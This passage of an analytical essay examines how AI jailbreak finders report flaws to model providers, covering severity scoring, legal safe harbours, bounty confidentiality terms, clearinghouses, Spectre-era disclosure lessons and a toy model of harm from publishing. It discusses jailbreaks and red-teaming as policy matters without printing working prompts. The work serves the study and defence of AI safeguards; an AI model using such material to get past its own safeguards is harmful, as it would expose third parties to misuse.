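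The total determines a level from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the result, for example if the provider can't quickly fix the jailbreak, but they can't lower it.

That rule makes it harder for a company to argue down a bad score, but the company still has plenty of discretion when it first assigns the scores. Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

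By this standard, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be CJS-0, since even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, from an earlier programme, similarly exclude harmful uses of a model that are already possible with other tools.

Asking what an attacker gains from a jailbreak is sensible, but the answer depends on which tools count as already available. Suppose jailbreaks can get two companies' models to plan the same attack. If each company counts the other's model as already available to attackers, both can score their own jailbreak at zero, and neither has to fix anything. The draft doesn't specify whether "comparable publicly deployed resources" include a rival's jailbroken model.

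The discoverability score could also put people who wait to publish at a disadvantage, because a jailbreak scores lower while it stays secret. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but if a provider uses the total to decide what to fix first, it will leave these people's reports until last.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been the software industry's common scale for about two decades. The CVSS formula is public, so a finder who disagrees with a vendor's score can calculate another and show where the two differ. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for jailbreaks, with public scoring rules and appeals to an independent expert. Senior staff would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include those decisions in its published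 statistics.

### What legal protection does a finder have?

People who look for jailbreaks usually have to break the provider's usage policy, so they may lose their accounts and could face legal action. Many companies offer security researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

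These promises may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour often belongs to a programme that excludes jailbreaks. In its May 2026 policy, for example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it excludes jailbreaks from the bounty. Some of the policy's rules also fit jailbreaks badly. Researchers aren't allowed to keep any data they collect, for instance, but someone who reports a jailbreak needs the model's answers as evidence.

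Anthropic probably wouldn't sue someone for sending in a jailbreak it had asked people to send. But a cautious finder, or a university's lawyers, may want a firmer assurance, and Anthropic reserves the right to decide who is acting in good faith.

Even a clear safe harbour has limits. Niels Ferguson kept quiet about the flaw in Intel's video protection in 2001 because he feared prosecution, and a promise from Intel wouldn't have bound a prosecutor. A finder whose jailbreak works on four companies' models needs a promise from each company. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action, so the company could still close the finder's account.

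Providers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that a company that records its models' risks may help people who later sue it for negligence. They suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. It might explain SpaceXAI's silence, though there is no direct evidence that it does. Ignoring a report would also be legally risky, because the finder has a dated copy of the email, which could show a court that the company was warned and did nothing.

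### How much should a finder keep secret?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the strong case for secrecy before a fix. With biology jailbreaks, there is also a case for keeping some things secret afterwards. Weapon-making instructions remain dangerous after the provider has blocked the prompt that produced them. The prompt may still work on another company's model, or someone may reword it to get past the fix. The second hole FozZy found in Hotmail's filter was similar to the first, which was already public by then. So a provider can reasonably ask finders to withhold prompts and answers for a long time, perhaps permanently.

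The bounty agreements cover far more than prompts and answers. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak and the provider takes four months to fix it. Under OpenAI's April terms, the tester couldn't tell anyone how long the fix took, because the agreement covers all findings and communications. After the fix, that information would be of little use to attackers, but customers and governments would learn a good deal from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public, and they are right about this kind of information.

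The agreements can also hinder repairs. If a tester finds a jailbreak through one company's bounty and it also works on a rival's model, it isn't clear whether the tester may warn the rival. A contract meant to prevent harm could then leave the rival's users exposed. Anthropic explicitly allows such warnings in its cyber programme, so a provider can evidently take jailbreak reports without this restriction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of the pressure it faced over Fable 5, rather than because the risk is smaller. The risks in biology may still justify stricter rules about publishing prompts, but they aren't a reason to stop testers from warning a rival in private.

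A strict agreement may also deter good testers. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one just to tell a company about its own faults, especially when they might not get paid. Commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's April round had no recourse if the company rejected their work. One commenter with an interest in the field wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, but anyone who does can still post their jailbreaks on X, as many already do, or sell them. Anthropic has warned that someone without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might turn to the black market.

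The finder also has no fixed date for publishing. Under its policy for software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, with no limit on how long that can take. When Anthropic finds flaws in other companies' software, it gives those companies 30 or 45 days. Schneier's old worry about vendors with no reason to hurry applies here too.

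Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower confidentiality agreement. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Under the proposal, bounties would run all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI's biology programme already accepts applications continuously, so the remaining dispute over that programme is mostly about confidentiality.

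### Can someone else pass on the report?

A finder who can't get a provider to act, or doesn't want to sign its agreement, can try an intermediary such as CERT/CC, which passed two jailbreaks on to seven companies in 2025. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. This should save finders from working out which companies to contact, but it can't force a company to respond.

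The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for them to share information about problems such as jailbreaks. If the members use the arrangement, a report to one company could help protect the others' users. Outsiders can't tell how much they use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures.

Other intermediaries pay finders. 0din, a bounty programme that Mozilla started in 2024, buys jailbreaks and sells customers early access to the reports. Businesses that use a model can then prepare before an attack becomes widely known, but everyone else hears later, and each additional customer could leak the reports. In 2000, Schneier raised the same objection to CERT/CC's paying subscribers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a competition with $300,000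 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. A contest rewards people for finding new jailbreaks, so it is less useful to someone who already has one and wants it fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a single independent clearinghouse to do most of these jobs. It would check finders' identities, take their reports all year round and grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. The companies could also use it to share training data for their classifiers. After the embargo, finders would get public credit and a reward paid for by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

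Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI may now have to apply to two bounty programs, sign two agreements, use Google's feedback button and send an email that may go unanswered. With a clearinghouse, the finder would send one report, and all four companies would have the same amount of time, whereas the seven companies that CERT/CC notified in 2025 had different amounts.

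Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say in their proposal how many days an embargo should last or what should happen if one company misses the deadline. If three companies fix the jailbreak in two weeks and the fourth takes three months, the clearinghouse has to choose between not telling the first three companies' customers about it and drawing attention to the fourth's weakness. Publishing a general description without the prompt would reduce that problem but not remove it.

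A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would also be worth stealing. After the Fable 5 shutdown, companies may not want to join a scheme that reports to governments. Those that did join would be paying the body that grades them, so the body would need protection from their influence.

The statistics would be the easiest part to start with, because providers could publish how long their fixes take without waiting for a clearinghouse or revealing any prompts.

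## Do the reasons for waiting carry over to AI models?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules on publication from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Patches are often easy to write, take only weeks, remove the flaw completely and spread quickly. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects people less than it seems to. The paper argued that AI researchers can't assume the same is true of their own field.

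In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible English. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month. That is often long enough for vendors to write a patch, but no one was about to produce a similar fix for fake news.

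### What publication gives each side

Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and use the knowledge and wouldn't have got it anyway. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made code widens the zone to include people with almost no skill, such as the Salon writer who read a rival's Hotmail in 1999. A jailbreak prompt that anyone can copy also widens it.

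Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. For them, the value of publication also depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. No simple and complete remedy existed short of giving up the master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

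Finders often say that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, because everyone in a field can make the same argument at once. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

Their main reason for caution was that much AI misuse exploits social habits. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it. They weren't writing about jailbreaks. Those are easier to deal with in one respect, because a provider can change its safeguards centrally, though it can't take back an answer that someone already has.

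Supporters of open publication had argued that attackers would build such tools anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Rowan Zellers and colleagues published Grover, a generator of fake news, partly to help people detect fake news. But they found that when they used their detector to discard the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect. A jailbreaker with a copy of a provider's classifier could use it the same way.

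Later work has mostly refined the argument. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the same factors to open-weight models. It agrees that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but notes that the balance varies with the model, its uses and which parts its maker releases. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) says research on attacks is essential for testing safeguards. It also suggests that many areas may lack engineering, deployment and maintenance, in which case publishing more attacks wouldn't necessarily lead to more defences.

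A provider can learn as much about a jailbreak from a good private report as from a public post. Publishing therefore helps defenders only by informing everyone else and by putting pressure on a provider that ignores reports.

### Six premises

The usual argument for waiting assumes that a fix exists, comes soon, is complete and reaches everyone. It also assumes that one vendor is responsible and that the possible victims are that vendor's own users. All six assumptions held reasonably well for Root Core's Hotmail flaw.

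Spectre, the processor flaw for which Project Zero made its longest exception, fits much less well. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can use these traces to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read, which may include passwords.

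| Premise | Hotmail flaw, 2001 | Spectre, 2018 | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | Yes | Partly | Usually a partial one | No |
| It comes soon | About three days | Partial fixes after about seven months | Days to months | No |
| It is complete | Apparently | No | Rarely | No |
| It reaches everyone | Yes, at once | Only those who install updates | Yes, but perhaps not in older versions | No |
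| One vendor is responsible | Yes | No, dozens | Often several | The maker can't change the copies |
| The victims are the vendor's users | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Often not |

People who handle software flaws noticed the problem with fixes before chatbots became popular. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues explored giving machine learning flaws the same kind of identification numbers as software flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that coordinated disclosure works for software but meets new difficulties when applied directly to machine learning. Piao and colleagues ask how a data scientist could "patch" such a flaw at all, for example by retraining the model. The classifier tests suggest that retraining usually fixes the flaw only partly.

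### Spectre and the wait for a complete fix

Horn (2018), of Project Zero, reported Spectre and the related flaw Meltdown to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. The news came out on January 3, 2018. Art Manion of CERT/CC told the US Senate that this was a week earlier than planned and that information had begun to appear publicly in November (Manion, 2018, in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

Even after seven months, the fixes were partial. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) called the available countermeasures stop-gaps and said a lasting solution would require changes to processors. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) acknowledged that replacing the processors already in use wasn't practical. A year later, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues wrote in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that they knew of no comprehensive software fix. They worked on Google's Chrome browser,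 which had relied on rules in its programming language to keep websites from reading each other's data. Google stopped treating those rules as a sufficient barrier and redesigned Chrome to keep websites in separate processes.

Researchers have also kept finding Spectre variants. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes an attack that exploited incomplete earlier fixes. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported another in September 2026, more than eight years after the first announcement. If Horn and the other finders had waited for a complete fix, they might still not have published.

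The embargo was still useful. According to Manion, the big software and service companies installed updates that protected many users at once. But one update stopped certain computers from starting, and another, for Windows 7, mistakenly let any user take complete control of the machine. A hastily retrained classifier won't do that much damage, but it may block a lot of legitimate work.

So the Spectre case supports waiting for a first useful fix, tested well enough not to cause more trouble than it prevents, but not waiting until the flaw is gone.

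### When the attacker is the customer

Jailbreaks differ most from the Hotmail and Spectre flaws in who gets hurt. A Hotmail user who read about Root Core's exploit could delete sensitive messages. A company that read about Spectre could install updates or move its most sensitive work off shared servers. But someone could use a jailbroken model to plan an attack on the computers of a hospital that has never used the model. Knowing about the jailbreak wouldn't tell the hospital's staff which machine to protect, and they should be installing security updates anyway.

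This greatly weakens one traditional argument for full disclosure, that people need the details to protect themselves. There are exceptions, such as a business that has built a product on the model and may be able to add its own filter or switch models, but it could often do so without seeing the prompt.

The same difference strengthens the argument about pressure. Schneier thought software companies were slow to fix flaws because their customers suffered most of the harm. With a jailbreak, much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, while a stricter classifier annoys those who are. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes a similar problem with Spectre, which it was rational for processor makers not to fix, even though security as a whole suffered. A finder can't count on customers to demand a fix, though AI providers have other reasons to act, including their reputations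 and, since the Fable 5 shutdown, the fear of government orders.

Jailbreak finders therefore have a good reason to make a provider's inaction public and a poor one to publish the working prompt.

### When the fix is incomplete

The simple model of harm assumed that the harm ended with the fix. To drop that assumption, let a secret jailbreak do 1 unit of harm a day and a public one 20, as before. The provider takes 30 days to fix it after a private report, or 10 days after publication. If the fix stops 90% of attacks, the jailbreak still does 0.1 units a day if it is secret and 2 if it is public. These are the totals over a year, all on invented numbers:

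| Share of attacks that the fix stops | Publish at once | Wait for the fix, then publish the method | Wait for the fix, then keep the method secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 99% | 271 | 97 | 33 |
| 90% | 910 | 700 | 64 |
| 50% | 3,750 | 3,380 | 198 |

A finder who waits for a complete fix can then publish everything without adding any harm. If the fix is only 90% effective, waiting prevents 210 units of harm, but publishing afterwards still adds about 636.

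Let *s* be the daily harm from a secret jailbreak, *p* the daily harm from a public one, *f* the share of attacks that the fix stops, *T* the number of days until the fix, and *H* the number of days over which harm is counted. Publishing the method after the fix then adds (1 − *f*)(*p* − *s*)(*H* − *T*) to the total harm. Waiting for the fix is a sufficient rule only if the benefits of publishing the full method outweigh that added harm.

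A rule of waiting for the fix also fails if the provider never produces one. Keeping quiet then leads to 365 units of harm over the year. If publication would force a fix within 10 days, publishing at once leads to 271 units if the fix stops 99% of attacks, but 910 if it stops 90%. Publishing does less harm than keeping quiet only if the fix stops more than about 98% of attacks. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a retrained classifier stopped more than that share of known attacks but a smaller share of variants. So even when a provider ignores a report, publishing a working jailbreak may do more harm than keeping quiet.

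The table probably exaggerates the harm from publication, because people lose interest in old jailbreaks and providers replace old models. If, 30 days after the fix, the harm fell to the level of a secret jailbreak, the total would shrink from 700 to about 120. On the other hand, the last column assumes that nobody leaks or rediscovers the method. The calculation also assumes that a fix that stops 90% of attempts prevents 90% of the harm, which overstates the fix's benefit if attackers can keep trying.

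### A fixed deadline

A disclosure deadline helps when a provider never answers. Without one, a frustrated finder may decide alone when to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws, and they present the case as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or break their promises.

But a deadline is an empty threat if the finder won't publish, as with Barton-Cooper's Grok jailbreak. If a finder does publish on the deadline, people outside the company may suffer because of its delay. Project Zero can accept that risk more easily because its reports rarely contain everything an attacker needs.

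A finder can avoid bluffing by promising to publish only the date of the report, the model, the general kind of harm and the fact that the provider hasn't fixed the flaw. Publishing these at the deadline would embarrass the provider without giving anyone the prompt.

### Announcing a flaw but not the method

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers weren't affected.

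Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, which takes time to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

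The announcement could be useful even without the methods, because an organisation can switch to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works. Culp similarly thought administrators could protect a network without seeing an exploit. There was also some urgency, because two companies had found weaknesses independently and others may well find them too.

The drawback was confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the National Security Agency called for the switch to speed up immediately, while the government said in a separate statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people, but it included nothing outsiders could use to check the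 claims.

A finder can sometimes prove a discovery without explaining it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on the July findings, points out that outsiders can easily check a complete attack on a signature scheme by running the code to see if it signs messages of their choice. In principle, the finder could keep the code, let a sceptic choose a message and send back the forged signature. This wouldn't work for an attack that is only somewhat faster than earlier ones.

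Something similar could work for jailbreaks. An independent tester could choose forbidden requests, and the finder could return the model's answers without revealing the prompt. The tester would have to verify that the answers came from that model, and would need permission to handle dangerous material. In the dispute between Pliny and Anthropic, a test like this would have been more informative than screenshots.

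Announcing only that a jailbreak exists is less useful than the December warning, because the potential victims have no newer standard to switch to. Testers also find jailbreaks so regularly that readers learn little from hearing about another. They would learn more from how serious the jailbreak is and how long the provider has left it unfixed.

### Publishing the method without the prompts

A finder can also describe how a jailbreak works in general terms and leave out the text a reader could copy. *ADVERSA* (2026) does this for jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the prompts but offered the full material to researchers who needed it to repeat the work. The author didn't notify the companies, on the grounds that the general methods were already public. That is a weak reason, since a company may not know that an old method still works on its newest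 model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets rules for a standard test of models, goes further. It withholds prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings from the public, but preserves them so that authorised auditors can check the results. Even the models' developers receive only the general failure and the safety property it affects, so that they don't train their models to pass the test. This makes sense for a benchmark but not for reporting a live jailbreak, because a provider can use even one working example to retrain a classifier.

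Leaving the prompts out of a published jailbreak delays novices, but it may not stop more capable people from using the method. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned published descriptions of jailbreaks into working attacks, and acknowledged that this could make misuse easier. Finders therefore can't assume that a method is safe to publish without its prompts, especially if they give enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work.

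### Telling every affected provider

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a fix by one company protects few people, because an attacker can switch to another company's model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would pass each report to everyone who subscribes to a relevant label, such as the name of a model. A government agency could subscribe to all reports about cyberattacks.

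A jailbreak is more likely to leak when more organisations know about it. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking it. With three organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With seven, as in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case, it is 13%, and with the 46 vendors on CERT/CC's list for Spectre and Meltdown, it would be about 60%. Manion told the Senate that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was largely a solved problem, but that disclosure to many vendors was not. *FLARE-AI* (2026) also describes flaws that affect several AI systems at once as a particular challenge.

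In Manion's experience, larger groups need shorter embargoes. They also have to wait for their slowest member, and coordinators sometimes leave out a vendor they don't trust to keep the secret. There are few leading AI providers, so this is less of a problem than it was with Spectre. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so a finder can't warn everyone who runs one without in effect publishing the jailbreak.

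Deciding when to tell governments about a flaw is harder. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Arm told some customers within 10 days of learning about the flaws but didn't tell US officials. Manion thought officials had waited "probably too long". Microsoft had a programme that gave some governments five days' notice of vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't have helped with Spectre and Meltdown, which leaked six days early. Manion also recognised that vendors hesitate because a government can be both a customer and a regulator. In Anthropic's case, a report of a narrow jailbreak led to a government order against its best models.

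### Waiting times set by severity

In software, serious flaws often get shorter deadlines, as they do under Anthropic's policy. When a jailbreak is more serious, the provider has more reason to fix it quickly, but if the fix is only partial, the finder also has more reason to keep the method secret for longer. In the model, multiplying every daily figure by 100 leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but with a 90% fix, the harm from publishing the method afterwards rises from about 636 units to more than 63,000. A single waiting period can't serve both purposes, because a dangerous jailbreak might need a fix within two weeks and secrecy about the prompt for years.

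Severity is hard to agree on. The government and Anthropic couldn't agree on it for Fable 5, and a provider that grades its own jailbreaks can give itself more time by choosing a low score. The right score may also change, because a method that gets only routine help from today's model could get much more from a stronger model with the same safeguards. Project Zero avoids these arguments by giving minor and critical flaws the same deadline, but it deals with flaws that a vendor can usually remove.
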